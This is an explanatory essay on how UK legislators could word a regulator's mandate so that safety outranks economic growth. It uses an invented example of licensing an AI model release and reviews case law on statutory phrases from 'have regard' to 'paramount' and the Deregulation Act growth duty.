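# How to draft a regulator's mandate so that safety outranks growth

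## What does it mean for safety to outrank growth?

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over an industry or activity. Regulators license banks, inspect nuclear plants, approve medicines and check that aircraft are fit to fly. Each has a mandate, which is the set of objectives, duties and powers that a statute gives it. Most regulators exist to protect the public from harm, and many must also support economic growth. Much of the time the two aims are compatible, because customers avoid products they distrust and an industry can take decades to recover from a disaster. But they sometimes conflict, as when a regulator must decide whether to approve a new product that would make a great deal of money but might also hurt a lot of people.

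Legislators can ask a regulator merely to consider growth, or exempt it from doing so. They can rank its objectives, write that safety comes first, or forbid it to consider cost at all. A minister could describe most of these to the public as "putting safety first", yet they leave the regulator with very different amounts of freedom. The phrase "safety outranks growth" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no gain ever justifies any extra risk, or that no gain justifies risk beyond a certain level. These meanings require different laws, so legislators have to choose one before they start drafting.

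### The parts of a mandate

The UK has around 90 regulators, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). Their statutes differ in detail but contain the same kinds of provision, including functions and powers. Functions are the regulator's jobs, such as issuing licences or investigating accidents. Powers are the legal means of doing those jobs, such as demanding documents, entering premises, imposing fines or refusing permission. A regulator that has a function but no matching power must rely on the firms it supervises to cooperate voluntarily.

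Objectives and duties govern how the regulator uses its powers. An objective is an outcome the regulator must pursue. A have-regard duty is weaker because the regulator must only consider a named matter when deciding, and need not achieve anything in particular. The UK's growth duty, in section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, is a have-regard duty, since regulators under it must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The verb in a provision is a better guide to its type than the label. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority's single statutory "duty" works as an objective because it names an outcome, which is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers.

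Parliament usually includes several of these provisions. Witnesses told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that ministers keep adding matters for regulators to consider, from competitiveness to net zero, and the committee concluded that some regulators now have too many, with no clear sense of priority. In an earlier inquiry, it found that the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, had several have-regard duties with no ranking among them, which left it largely free to choose what to focus on. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, warned that with too many objectives "cherry-picking is inevitable". Some statutes do rank a regulator's objectives. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has two primary objectives and two secondary ones.

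Not every witness wanted more ranking. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, argued that a regulator struggles to respond to change if legislation fixes its whole approach. That is a good argument against writing methods into a statute, but a much weaker one against a ranking, because Parliament can put safety above growth in one sentence and leave the regulator to choose its own tests, rules and penalties. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, raised a harder objection. He thinks a regulator's job is to hold competing objectives in the right balance. If he is right, a ranking takes away the job Parliament created the regulator to do.

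### Who can hold a regulator to its mandate

Ministers have considerable influence over formally independent regulators. They appoint senior figures, set some regulators' budgets, and can issue a ministerial steer, a formal statement of the priorities a regulator should follow. A minister who wants faster approvals can therefore press a regulator for them without changing its statute. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found that ministers' guidance too often listed everything the Government cared about and avoided the trade-offs. Parliament can question a regulator's leaders and amend the Act, but the committee thought parliamentary scrutiny too often followed the news.

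In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A developer might bring a claim after a refusal, or a campaign group after an approval. According to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's outline for the public, the claim challenges how the body made its decision, and the court will not replace that decision with the one it would have preferred. Even if the claimant wins, the body can make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully.

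This restraint matters most when a statute names several considerations and leaves their weight open. The leading authority is *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Tesco wanted to build a superstore in Witney and offered £6.6 million for a relief road, but the Secretary of State preferred a rival's site. Planning law required the minister to "have regard" to all material considerations, and Tesco argued that he had disregarded its offer. The House of Lords rejected Tesco's case. Lord Keith held that courts decide whether a consideration is relevant, while the decision maker decides how much weight to give it, unless the decision is irrational. Lord Hoffmann added that a planning authority may give a relevant consideration "no weight at all". A judge who reweighed the considerations would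 have to decide whether the development was a good idea, which Parliament had left to the decision maker.

Lord Hoffmann's reasoning about planning law also applies to any regulator whose statute is a list of things to consider. If an Act only requires a regulator to have regard to safety and to growth, the regulator is probably acting lawfully whether it favours growth nearly every time or safety nearly every time. If legislators want safety to prevail, they have to put the ranking in the text. A court can then treat a regulator that reverses the ranking as having misread the law. Without the ranking, the same decision would be a matter of judgement, which a court would not overturn just because it disagreed.

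### Three decision rules

A mandate that ranks safety above growth must also make clear how the regulator should apply that ranking. Most ways of applying it follow one of three rules. In these rules, each option open to the regulator has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, beyond the risk that exists anyway, and an economic gain *G*. *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, in the same monetary units as *G*.

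**Balancing** means adding up gains and losses and choosing the best total:

> choose the option with the highest *G* − *pL*

A balancing regulator cares about safety and will be very cautious if *L* is large enough. This is a respectable position, but it doesn't rank safety above growth, because enough growth can still outweigh a loss of safety. Many politicians talk about AI this way. In a Lords debate in June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, the Conservative peer Mark Harper wanted existing regulators to adopt principles for AI and to balance those principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

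**Strict priority** means taking the safest option every time, and letting growth decide only between options that are equally safe:

> choose the option with the lowest *p*; if several tie, choose the one among them with the highest *G*

Economists call such an ordering lexicographic, after the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only once the first letters match.

A **safety threshold** is a limit on risk, *t*. The regulator throws out every option above the limit and weighs up whatever remains:

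> among the options with *p* no greater than *t*, choose the one with the highest *G* − *pL*

Safety outranks growth at the limit, since no gain can rescue an option that fails it. Below the limit the regulator balances.

Thresholds are common in dangerous industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers the region between such thresholds.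 Risk there is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that leaves room for asking what a further precaution would cost. The same idea of tolerable risk is central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's framework for decisions. So even nuclear regulators do not practise strict priority, because they still argue about what is practicable below the limit they set.

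### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a new AI model. The regulator can refuse, allow a restricted release (say, to vetted customers only), or allow a full release. The regulator values the possible disaster at £200 billion.

| Option | Added risk of disaster | Economic gain | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
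|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | none | none | none | £0 |
| Restricted release | 0.1% | £6bn | £0.2bn | £5.8bn |
| Full release | 1% | £10bn | £2bn | £8bn |

Under balancing, the regulator allows full release, because £8 billion is more than £5.8 billion. Under strict priority, it refuses release, because refusal is the only option that adds no risk. With a threshold of 0.2%, it rules out full release and then allows restricted release, which is worth £5.8 billion more than refusal. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the different decisions come only from the rule.

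The balancing result depends on setting *L*, the value placed on the disaster, at £200 billion. Moving from restricted to full release brings an extra £4 billion and an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk, so a balancing regulator would prefer restricted release only if it valued the disaster at more than about £444 billion. It would refuse release altogether only above £6 trillion. A mandate to balance gives no guidance on how to set *L*, and a disaster without precedent has no market price, so the decision goes to whichever side gets its estimate of *L* accepted.

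Strict priority has the opposite defect, because the sizes of the risk and the gain barely matter. The regulator would refuse the restricted release even if the risk were one in a billion and the gain were £10 trillion. So long as refusal adds no risk, it can never approve a model that adds any. Refusal is not always the safest course, since a model that helps engineers find and repair security flaws may prevent disasters as well as cause them, and this would sometimes change the regulator's decision. But growth would still count only when two options were equally safe, and estimates of risk are almost never identical. A legislature that wants this result could get it more honestly by leaving growth out of the mandate.

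That makes the threshold the most promising reading of "safety outranks growth" for a body that is supposed to approve some things. Its most obvious weakness is that the outcome depends on the number chosen. In the example, any threshold below 0.1% leads to refusal, and any threshold of 1% or more permits the full release. A statute that requires "an acceptable level of safety" but leaves the level to be argued case by case does little to rank safety above growth. Koessler and colleagues point out that choosing the level already involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of precautions should count. Regulators therefore still have to balance safety against growth, but the balancing happens earlier, before anyone is considering a particular product and the money it could make. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a limit set in advance makes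 it harder for people to justify a risk they already wanted to take. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

Estimating the risk is a bigger difficulty. Aviation has a long record of flights and failures, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has nothing comparable, and Koessler and colleagues called estimates of its risks highly unreliable. They also warned that a risk threshold gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. In the invented case, a developer that persuades the regulator to accept an estimate of 0.19% instead of 1% turns a forbidden release into the best available option. They advised using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them, and relying mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do some specified dangerous thing. Leading developers now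 work largely with capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

The same review found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often have no criteria for the total risk. If the risks are independent, ten restricted releases at 0.1% each carry a combined chance of disaster just under 1%, about the same as the single full release that the threshold excluded. The aviation limit applies per flight-hour and the nuclear limits per plant-year. An AI limit would also need a unit, and "per model" may be the wrong one.

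In the UK the choice between these rules is still open. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, estimated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, no defined risk thresholds and no adequate power to halt a deployment. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator, so Parliament may have to write such a mandate soon.

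## How strongly do words from "have regard" to "paramount" bind?

Once legislators have chosen a decision rule, they need words that a court will enforce. English law has many phrases for favouring one aim over another, and several sound stronger than they are. The weakest control only how carefully a decision maker must consider an aim. Stronger ones control how much weight it must give that aim, and a few control the decision itself.

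The leading cases are about wind turbines, post offices, national parks and children. None involves a regulator choosing between safety and growth, so any lesson for such a regulator is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for the weaker phrases, because judges often apply a phrase's interpretation from one field of law to another.

### Duties to consider

"Have regard", the wording of the UK's growth duty, is the weakest of these wordings. In *New Forest National Park Authority v Secretary of State*, Mr Justice Mould (2025) quoted a definition from an earlier planning case, *Howell* (2014), under which a matter covered by such a duty is not "some sort of trump card" and the duty creates no presumption in favour of a particular result.

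A decision maker can breach even a duty as weak as "have regard to". In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Secretary of State for the Environment and Others*, Lord Hoffmann said that a decision maker may lawfully give a relevant consideration no weight if it has rational planning grounds, but commits a breach by wrongly believing that the law forbids taking it into account. So a regulator with a duty to have regard to safety must at least read the safety evidence.

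"Due regard" sounds only slightly firmer, but courts have read much more into it. The phrase is best known from the public sector equality duty, now in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Lord Justice Aikens (2008) gave the standard account of this duty in *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a case under an older disability statute. The case concerned a proposal to close an accessible local post office, according to a summary by Equally Ours, a network of equality organisations. Aikens held that a public body must perform the duty before and while it considers a policy, and must do so "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". It cannot delegate the duty or treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and it should preferably keep records. The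 duty does not require it to achieve any particular result.

That was enough to defeat the Government in *Bracking* (2013). A minister had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live independently, and to pass its money to local authorities. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the Court of Appeal found a breach because nobody had properly drawn the minister's attention to the possible harm to disabled people or to her legal duties. A general concern for equality was not enough, according to the extracts in *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. Officials also had to be rigorous in their inquiries and could not simply tell a minister what she wanted to hear. The claimants won a reconsideration, but ministers reached the same decision after looking at the evidence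 again, and the fund closed in 2015.

A few months after *Bracking*, the same court considered the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for tenants with more bedrooms than the rules allowed. The cut posed an obvious risk to disabled people who needed a room of their own. Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* explains that the court held the minister had complied with his legal duties because he knew about the duties and the risk, and had considered both alongside the budget. The cases came out differently because of what each minister knew, and the court did not compare how much harm the policies did.

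Judges also disagree about how much investigation the duty demands. In *Bracking*, the Court of Appeal said that ministers must assess the risk and extent of any adverse impact before adopting a policy. White and Milford (2020), two barristers, reported that a High Court judge had since doubted this rule. She could not overrule the Court of Appeal, but a drafter who wants a regulator to assess risk would do better to write that into the statute than to rely on courts to read it into the word "due".

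A regulator with a duty of due regard to safety would probably breach it by approving an AI model without asking what the developer's tests had found. But it could read the results carefully, understand that they were alarming, and still approve the model for the sake of growth without breaching the duty.

### Special regard

Section 66 of the Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990 requires "special regard" to the desirability of preserving listed buildings and their settings. In *Barnwell Manor Wind Energy Limited v East Northamptonshire District Council* (2014), a developer lost its planning permission because of the word "special". An inspector had allowed four wind turbines in the settings of more than 40 protected heritage assets (Ellis, 2014, *The Court of Appeal on wind turbines and heritage assets*). The High Court quashed his decision, and the Court of Appeal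 upheld that ruling.

The inspector was entitled to judge how much harm the turbines would do, but he then had to give that harm "considerable weight and importance", according to the case report in Estates Gazette. This departs from *Tesco*, where the decision maker could decide the weight. Under section 66, Parliament has fixed part of the weight in advance, and a judge can ask whether the decision maker applied it.

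The inspector could still have lawfully approved the turbines if he had given the harm considerable weight and found that the benefits outweighed it. So the phrase helps against a regulator that treats safety as an ordinary factor, but much less against one that knows the correct wording. In another heritage case, *Palmer* (2016), Lord Justice Lewison held that if a decision maker refers to the statutory duty and the relevant policies, a court will infer that it complied unless something positively suggests otherwise. A regulator's lawyers could therefore meet much of that test with a standard paragraph, and the challenger would then have to raise a substantial doubt about compliance.

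### Seek to further

National park law allows a nearly controlled comparison of two phrases, because Parliament replaced one with the other and left most of the surrounding law alone. Public bodies whose decisions affected a park used to have to "have regard to" its statutory purposes. Since December 2023, under section 245 of the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act, they "must seek to further" those purposes. Protected landscapes outside the parks, then called Areas of Outstanding Natural Beauty, got a matching duty.

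Mould's New Forest judgment, the first to interpret the new words, concerned an owner's proposal to add a bedroom over the back of Badger Cottage. The local plan limited extensions to 30% above the 1982 floor area. Earlier extensions had already taken the cottage to about 56% above that, and the bedroom would take it to about 76%. An inspector accepted that this breached the limit, but gave the breach "very little weight" because the extension would do no visible harm, and granted permission.

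The park authority went to court, where its lawyer argued that the inspector, who never mentioned the new duty, had overlooked it, and that the duty required him to look for ways to enhance the park as well as protect it. Mould dismissed the claim. He held that the substance of the inspector's reasoning was what mattered, and that an inspector who finds that a development will leave the park unharmed has done enough to further its conservation. He based the second point on a House of Lords decision on heritage law, in which "preserving" an area's character included leaving it as it was.

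Putting a number on a safety threshold may not make it binding. The cottage clearly exceeded the 30% limit, but the breach had almost no effect because the limit was in a local plan. Planning law allows a decision maker to judge a proposal against the whole plan and to depart from the plan if other considerations justify it. A risk limit in a regulator's guidance could be overridden in the same way, unless the statute forbids approvals above it.

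Badger Cottage did not harm the park, so the judge did not have to decide what the duty requires when a development is harmful, but he addressed the question anyway. In his view, an authority must do more than weigh the harm in the overall balance. It must decide whether the development conflicts with the park's purposes and, if it does, explain why permission is still justified. It may also need to consider measures to reduce or offset the harm.

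Those remarks were not binding, but the issue came up directly before the same judge three months later. In *Campaign for the Protection of Rural England v Secretary of State* (Mould, 2025), the minister had approved 165 homes at Cranbrook, in the High Weald. She found that they would do limited harm to a protected landscape and gave that harm great weight, but allowed them because of a compelling need for housing. The campaigners argued, on a natural reading of the words, that nobody can seek to conserve a landscape by permitting harm to it. Mould rejected this argument, and his earlier view of harmful developments became part of the reason for a decision. He reasoned that planning decisions in England involve weighing many considerations, and that on the campaigners' reading any unavoidable harm, however slight or temporary, would settle the matter. Parliament could legislate for that,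 he held, but "clear language would be needed".

The new verb does change what a court looks for. In the New Forest case, Mould drew on a Welsh dispute about a motorway extension, in which the Act required ministers to take reasonable steps to "further" the conservation of wildlife sites. The judge in that dispute had asked whether the minister took those steps, not whether she gave conservation extra weight. A regulator with a duty to seek to further safety would presumably have to show what it had done to reduce a risk before accepting the remaining risk. That is a useful requirement, although the regulator could still give growth as its reason for accepting the remaining risk.

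The duty has had some effect outside the courtroom. In an early case over a car park extension in the Dedham Vale, the minister conceded, according to Landmark Chambers' *Secretary of State concedes early legal challenge on new protected landscapes duty*. A concession sets no precedent. But the Government's nuclear taskforce was concerned enough about litigation and delay to recommend going back to "have regard", as 39 Essex Chambers' *Going Nuclear* describes. Ministers kept the duty but promised to legislate that developers of nationally significant infrastructure need not pay financial compensation to comply with it, according to Burges Salmon's *Building our nuclear nation*. The effort developers and officials have put into the phrase suggests that it makes a difference.

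### The Sandford principle

The two statutory purposes of national parks are to conserve and enhance their natural beauty, wildlife and cultural heritage, and to promote the public's understanding and enjoyment of them. In 1974 a committee chaired by Lord Sandford pointed out that too many visitors could destroy the qualities they came for. It advised that conservation "must prevail" where the conflict became acute. Parliament gave this rule, known as the Sandford principle, legal force in 1995.

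The statute's wording differs slightly from Lord Sandford's. If the purposes appear to conflict, a public body "must attach greater weight" to conservation, but otherwise they rank equally. This is an attractive model for a regulator whose aims agree most of the time, since it can promote both until it has to choose, without treating every economic benefit as a threat to safety.

Two features make the clause weaker than it looks. The first is its narrow trigger. In *Stubbs*, an earlier case against the Lake District's park authority, Mr Justice Dove held that the clause applies only where management can no longer accommodate both purposes and the authority has to choose between them. Ordinary friction is not enough. Walkers wear away popular paths, for example, but the authority can repair them. The authority itself judges whether management can still accommodate both purposes.

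A similar clause might fail for AI. A developer might offer monitoring, restricted access and a promise to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A regulator that wants to approve the model could then conclude that these measures manage the conflict, so the duty to favour safety never applies. Under the reasoning in *Stubbs*, a court would be slow to interfere with that judgement, even if the measures later proved useless.

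The second feature is the phrase "greater weight", which allows a decision-maker to approve a scheme despite some harm to the purpose it favours. Burlington Slate wanted to open the caverns of a quarry near Elterwater, in the Lake District, to tourists, who would travel between viewing platforms by zip wire. The planning officer expected up to 294 visitors and 98 vehicle movements a day in the peak season. She found a low level of harm to cultural heritage, so the purposes conflicted. She gave conservation greater weight, as the Act required, and still concluded that the benefits well outweighed the harm. The committee split three to three, and the chair's casting vote approved the scheme.

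Mould (2025), in *Friends of the Lake District v Lake District National Park Authority*, set out the committee's debate. One member said that any increase in cars went against conservation. The authority's head of development management replied with a deliberately extreme example, a scheme that brings enormous benefits to visitors and generates one extra car. He said that giving greater weight to conservation would not force the committee to refuse it. The chair had just explained the principle differently, saying that in an "either or" case they had to go with conservation. Under the chair's version, the committee would have to refuse the scheme because of the one car. Mould held that everyone who explained the principle had done so correctly. He seems to have treated the chair's remark as shorthand, since he described the duty throughout as one of giving greater weight.

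The campaigners argued that the authority had misunderstood the principle, according to *Zip-wires in caverns* by Brett and Westaway, the barristers for the two sides. The court dismissed the claim, so the permission stood, although the officer had found a conflict, given more weight to conservation and still favoured the visitors.

Expressed in the terms of the AI example in the previous section, a greater-weight clause multiplies the expected loss by some number *w*:

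> choose the option with the highest *G* − *w* × *pL*, where *w* is greater than 1

A weight of 1.5 satisfies the words "greater weight", but full release of the model still scores higher, at £7 billion (£10 billion less 1.5 times £2 billion) against £5.7 billion for restricted release. Restricted release scores highest only when *w* exceeds about 2.2, and refusal only when it exceeds 30. The Act gives no value for *w*. A greater-weight clause is therefore a form of balancing with extra caution, and creates neither strict priority nor a threshold.

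The national parks legislation uses a different method to subordinate economic interests more firmly. Park authorities must also "seek to foster the economic and social well-being of local communities", but only "in pursuing" the two purposes. The economic duty is not a third purpose, so it does not rank equally with them even when there is no conflict. Legislators could treat growth the same way, as something a safety regulator supports while doing its safety work and not as a separate aim.

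### A primary consideration, or the paramount one

The words "a primary consideration" come from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the leading British case on them is the Supreme Court's *ZH (Tanzania) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). The Home Office wanted to remove a Tanzanian woman who had twice pretended to be Somali when seeking asylum. The lower courts thought her British children, aged 12 and nine, could reasonably be expected to go with her. The Supreme Court unanimously found in the family's favour, even though the mother had conceived the children when her immigration status was precarious.

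Making the children's interests "a primary consideration" meant considering them first, according to New Law Journal's *ZH (Tanzania) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), but the cumulative effect of other considerations could still outweigh them. Lord Kerr, quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, took the stronger view that the children's interests "must rank higher than any other" factor, although they would not prevail in every case.

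If no single factor outranks the children's interests but several together can outweigh them, the number of other factors in a statute matters a great deal. A regulator might accept that growth alone cannot outweigh safety, but decide that growth, competitiveness, regional jobs and national security together do. This is a practical risk because ministers readily add matters for regulators to consider. *ZH* was also a human rights case, in which the court assesses for itself whether an interference with family life is proportionate. The same words would probably help a claimant less in an ordinary judicial review.

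The comment on UKSC Blog describes the court as giving the children's interests "paramount weight". That would be a mistake in family law, where "paramount" has a stricter meaning. The classic authority is *J v C* (1970), which concerned a Spanish boy who had spent most of his life with English foster parents. His parents had done nothing wrong and wanted him back in Spain. The statute made the child's welfare paramount, and the House of Lords left him with the foster parents.

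Lord MacDermott's explanation of "paramount" is still used. The court considers everything relevant, including the parents' wishes and claims, and then takes the course that is best for the child. The parents' wishes can influence the court's view of what is best, but they cannot outweigh that view once the court has formed it.

This is strict priority, and it works reasonably well in a family court because the judge has to place the child somewhere and each possible home has advantages and risks. But a licensing body can always refuse, so "paramount" in the sense of *J v C* would stop it approving anything that added risk. If the statute plainly expected the body to approve things, a court might avoid that result by giving "paramount" a softer meaning. Nobody could be sure which reading would prevail until someone litigated it, perhaps over a model already in use.

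### Limits

In the Cranbrook case, Mould held that Parliament would need clear language to make harm decisive. The Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017 contain an example. Under them, an authority may approve a project affecting certain wildlife sites "only after having ascertained that it will not adversely affect the integrity" of the site. Mould called this a clear prohibition and contrasted it with the qualified duty to seek to further a purpose.

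The wording differs from everything lower on the scale in two ways. The authority does not compare the harm with the benefits at this stage, so a more profitable project has no better chance of passing. Doubt also counts against approval, because the authority must be certain that the site will come to no harm. For frontier AI, where estimates of risk are unreliable, the treatment of doubt may matter more. A regulator that doesn't know a model's risk can still approve it under a rule against approving models "whose risk exceeds the limit", but not under a rule that it may approve "only after it has ascertained" that the risk is within the limit.

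As an exception, the regulations let an authority approve a harmful project if there is no alternative and the project must go ahead for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be economic. Growth can therefore still take priority, but the project's supporters have to pass a separate, harder test, and do so openly. Legislators who copy this structure will need to decide whether to include the exception. A government can make up for the loss of part of a wildlife site by creating habitat elsewhere, but a catastrophe caused by an AI system might have no equivalent remedy.

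New Zealand's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion by interpreting a single verb. In *Environmental Defence Society v New Zealand King Salmon* (2014), a company wanted to farm salmon in the Marlborough Sounds. National coastal policy required decision makers to "avoid" adverse effects on areas of outstanding natural character and landscape. A board of inquiry found that one of the proposed farms would harm such an area, but approved it anyway because it treated the policy as one factor in an overall judgement that also included the economic benefits.

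A majority of the court held that the board had got the law wrong. It read "avoid" in its ordinary sense of "prevent from happening". The relevant Act required local plans to give effect to the coastal policy, so the board could not weigh the policy against the value of the fish. The policy also used milder language for less special places, which made it hard to argue that the drafters had chosen "avoid" carelessly. However, the court thought a minor or passing effect was unlikely to require a ban.

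The New Zealand board and the English minister each found harm to a protected place and thought the benefits justified it. The board lost because it had been told to avoid the harm, while the minister won because her duty was to seek to further conservation. Some of the difference comes from the two planning systems, and an English court would not have to follow a New Zealand decision. But *King Salmon* and the Habitats Regulations both suggest that a short, unqualified instruction about the result is more effective than a strong adjective attached to a duty to consider.

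### The scale of wording

The order in the table is approximate, and "special regard" and "seek to further" could reasonably change places. The answers in the last column are all inferences from the cases above, and they assume that the statute applies the phrase to safety and that the regulator has chosen growth at safety's expense.

| Wording | What it compels | Would a court quash the decision? |
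|---|---|---|
| "Have regard to" | The regulator must consider safety, but chooses its weight | No, unless the regulator overlooked safety or acted irrationally |
| "Due regard" | The regulator must consider safety rigorously, with proper information, before it decides | Only for careless consideration, and the regulator could then make the same decision again |
| "Special regard" | The regulator must give considerable weight to any harm it finds | Yes, if it treated the harm as an ordinary factor; otherwise probably not |
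| "Seek to further" | The regulator must justify any decision that makes people less safe | Yes, if it gave no adequate justification |
| "Greater weight" when aims conflict | The regulator must favour safety once it finds a conflict it cannot manage | Yes, if it found such a conflict and weighted the aims equally; no, if a large gain outweighed a small risk |
| "A primary consideration" | The regulator must consider safety first and rank it above any other single factor | Probably, if growth was the only thing on the other side |
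| "Paramount" | The regulator must take the safest course | Yes, if the court followed *J v C* |
| "Avoid", or "may approve only after having ascertained" | The regulator must refuse anything that fails the safety test | Yes, unless the statute contained an exception that applied |

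## What do growth duties require, and how can a regulator be exempted?

The UK's growth duty uses "have regard", the weakest wording on that scale. A safety regulator can satisfy it by considering growth and giving it little weight. Exemption can still matter, because even a weak duty makes growth a lawful reason for a decision, which it might not have been before, and the Government plans to strengthen this one. Anyone designing a new safety body therefore has to decide whether the duty should apply to it.

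### The wording of section 108

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* applies the growth duty to "a person exercising a regulatory function", so the duty attaches to particular functions and not to a body as a whole. Section 111 defines these functions broadly to include setting requirements, conditions or standards for an activity, giving guidance about it, and enforcing any of these. Licensing AI models would almost certainly count. Bringing or conducting a prosecution does not count, nor does conducting a civil case. These exceptions are narrow, according to the *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), so a regulator must still consider growth when it decides whether to investigate a firm or start a civil claim against it.

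The regulator "must" have regard to "the desirability of promoting economic growth", so considering it is compulsory. The phrase presupposes that growth is desirable, and the Act does not define it. The Department for Business and Trade's statutory guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), asks regulators to consider the whole UK economy over the medium to long term, not just their own sector. A cautious regulator can use this guidance to argue that a serious accident would scare off customers and investors for years, but a developer could also use it to argue that delaying its product makes every other industry less productive.

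Under subsection (2), the regulator must "in particular" consider how important it is for growth that "regulatory action is taken only when it is needed" and that any action is proportionate. The guidance overstates this by saying that regulators must "ensure" their action is necessary and proportionate. The Act requires them only to consider the importance of doing so. A regulator that considered this and then acted on thin evidence of danger would probably not have breached section 108, though it might face other legal objections.

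The subsection does push regulators towards restraint. A regulator could promote growth in many ways, such as by setting a clear standard that gives customers confidence, but Parliament picked out only acting less often and less heavily. The word "needed" is awkward for frontier AI, where a regulator may have to act before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous. It is also unclear how the word applies to a licensing system. If the law already bans release without a licence, a refusal could count as regulatory action that needs a justification, or as no action at all.

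### The aim of the duty and the 2024 guidance

According to the *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, a review of an earlier code of practice found that regulators tended to treat growth "as subsidiary to their statutory duties". Other reviews found that businesses faced inconsistent or disproportionate enforcement. Lord Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, recommended making regulators take proper account of the economic consequences of their actions.

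Section 108 only partly achieves that aim. It requires regulators to consider growth, but Parliament did not state that growth ranks equally with their other duties, and a regulator can still decide that other duties outweigh it. Assuming that growth always comes second is riskier, because under *Tesco*, the superstore case, a regulator makes an error if it treats a relevant matter as something the law forbids it to consider. A regulator under the growth duty therefore needs authority in its own statute to adopt a standing rule of "safety first".

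Under section 110, ministers can issue guidance on the duty after consulting on a draft and getting both Houses of Parliament to approve it. Regulators must have regard to the guidance too. They can depart from it if they properly conclude that a passage is irrelevant or that other considerations outweigh it, and they should record their reasons.

The 2024 guidance is fairly reassuring on safety. The purpose of the duty is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections", and the duty does not excuse a breach of any other duty. A regulator may consider growth and decide that its other duties take precedence. But this settles few disputes, because they are usually about whether a protection is necessary. A developer that objects to another month of testing will say that the testing is unnecessary. The guidance leaves the regulator to strike "the right balance", which is balancing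 in the sense used earlier, with the regulator setting the weights.

Another passage of the guidance matters more to a regulator meant to put safety first, because it suggests that the duty can empower a regulator to choose "a more innovative or trade-friendly option which would otherwise have been discounted". A public body must not base a decision on something its statute makes irrelevant. If an Act were concerned only with safety, a regulator that approved a risky product because it would create jobs could lose in court. The growth duty mostly removes that objection. It can therefore protect a regulator that chooses to favour growth, even if it is too weak to require that choice.

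The guidance's advice on innovation would also suit a frontier AI body poorly. The guidance suggests that one sign of a regulator that supports innovation is a focus on "the application of a technology rather than the technology itself". A body that tests models before release is regulating the technology itself. It could lawfully depart from this advice, but it would have to explain why, and a developer's lawyers could quote the advice against it.

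It is unclear whether any court or appeal body has decided a case on section 108, so these points are inferences from the general law on "have regard". Section 108 is most likely to face a demanding test in an appeal where another body remakes the regulator's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority did this in 2025 and 2026 for water companies that disputed the price limits set by Ofwat, the water regulator. In judicial review, a judge lets the regulator decide how much weight to give growth, but an appeal body that decides afresh can choose the weight itself. Legislators who create a right of appeal against an AI regulator therefore need to make the ranking of safety above growth bind the appeal body as well.

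### Which safety regulators are under the duty

The duty covers only the functions that a minister lists in an order under section 109. The minister must first consult whoever exercises those functions, and both Houses must approve the order. The first order, the Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017, took effect on 29 March that year. It applies to most national regulators, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* page.

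Those regulators include several whose main job is to prevent deaths. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) reproduces the department's list, which includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Care Quality Commission and the Drinking Water Inspectorate. The duty does not apply to local authorities or fire and rescue authorities. In workplace safety, the Health and Safety Executive inspects factories and councils inspect most shops and offices. Both enforce the same safety law, but only the Executive has to consider growth.

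Some omissions from the list have a clear explanation. Section 109 forbids ministers to list functions devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and the main financial regulators have their own growth provision. The 2024 guidance confirms that councils are outside the duty but does not explain why. The list as a whole does not reflect how dangerous an industry is, since it includes nuclear power and excludes fire authorities. A body's omission is therefore poor evidence that Parliament wanted it to put safety first.

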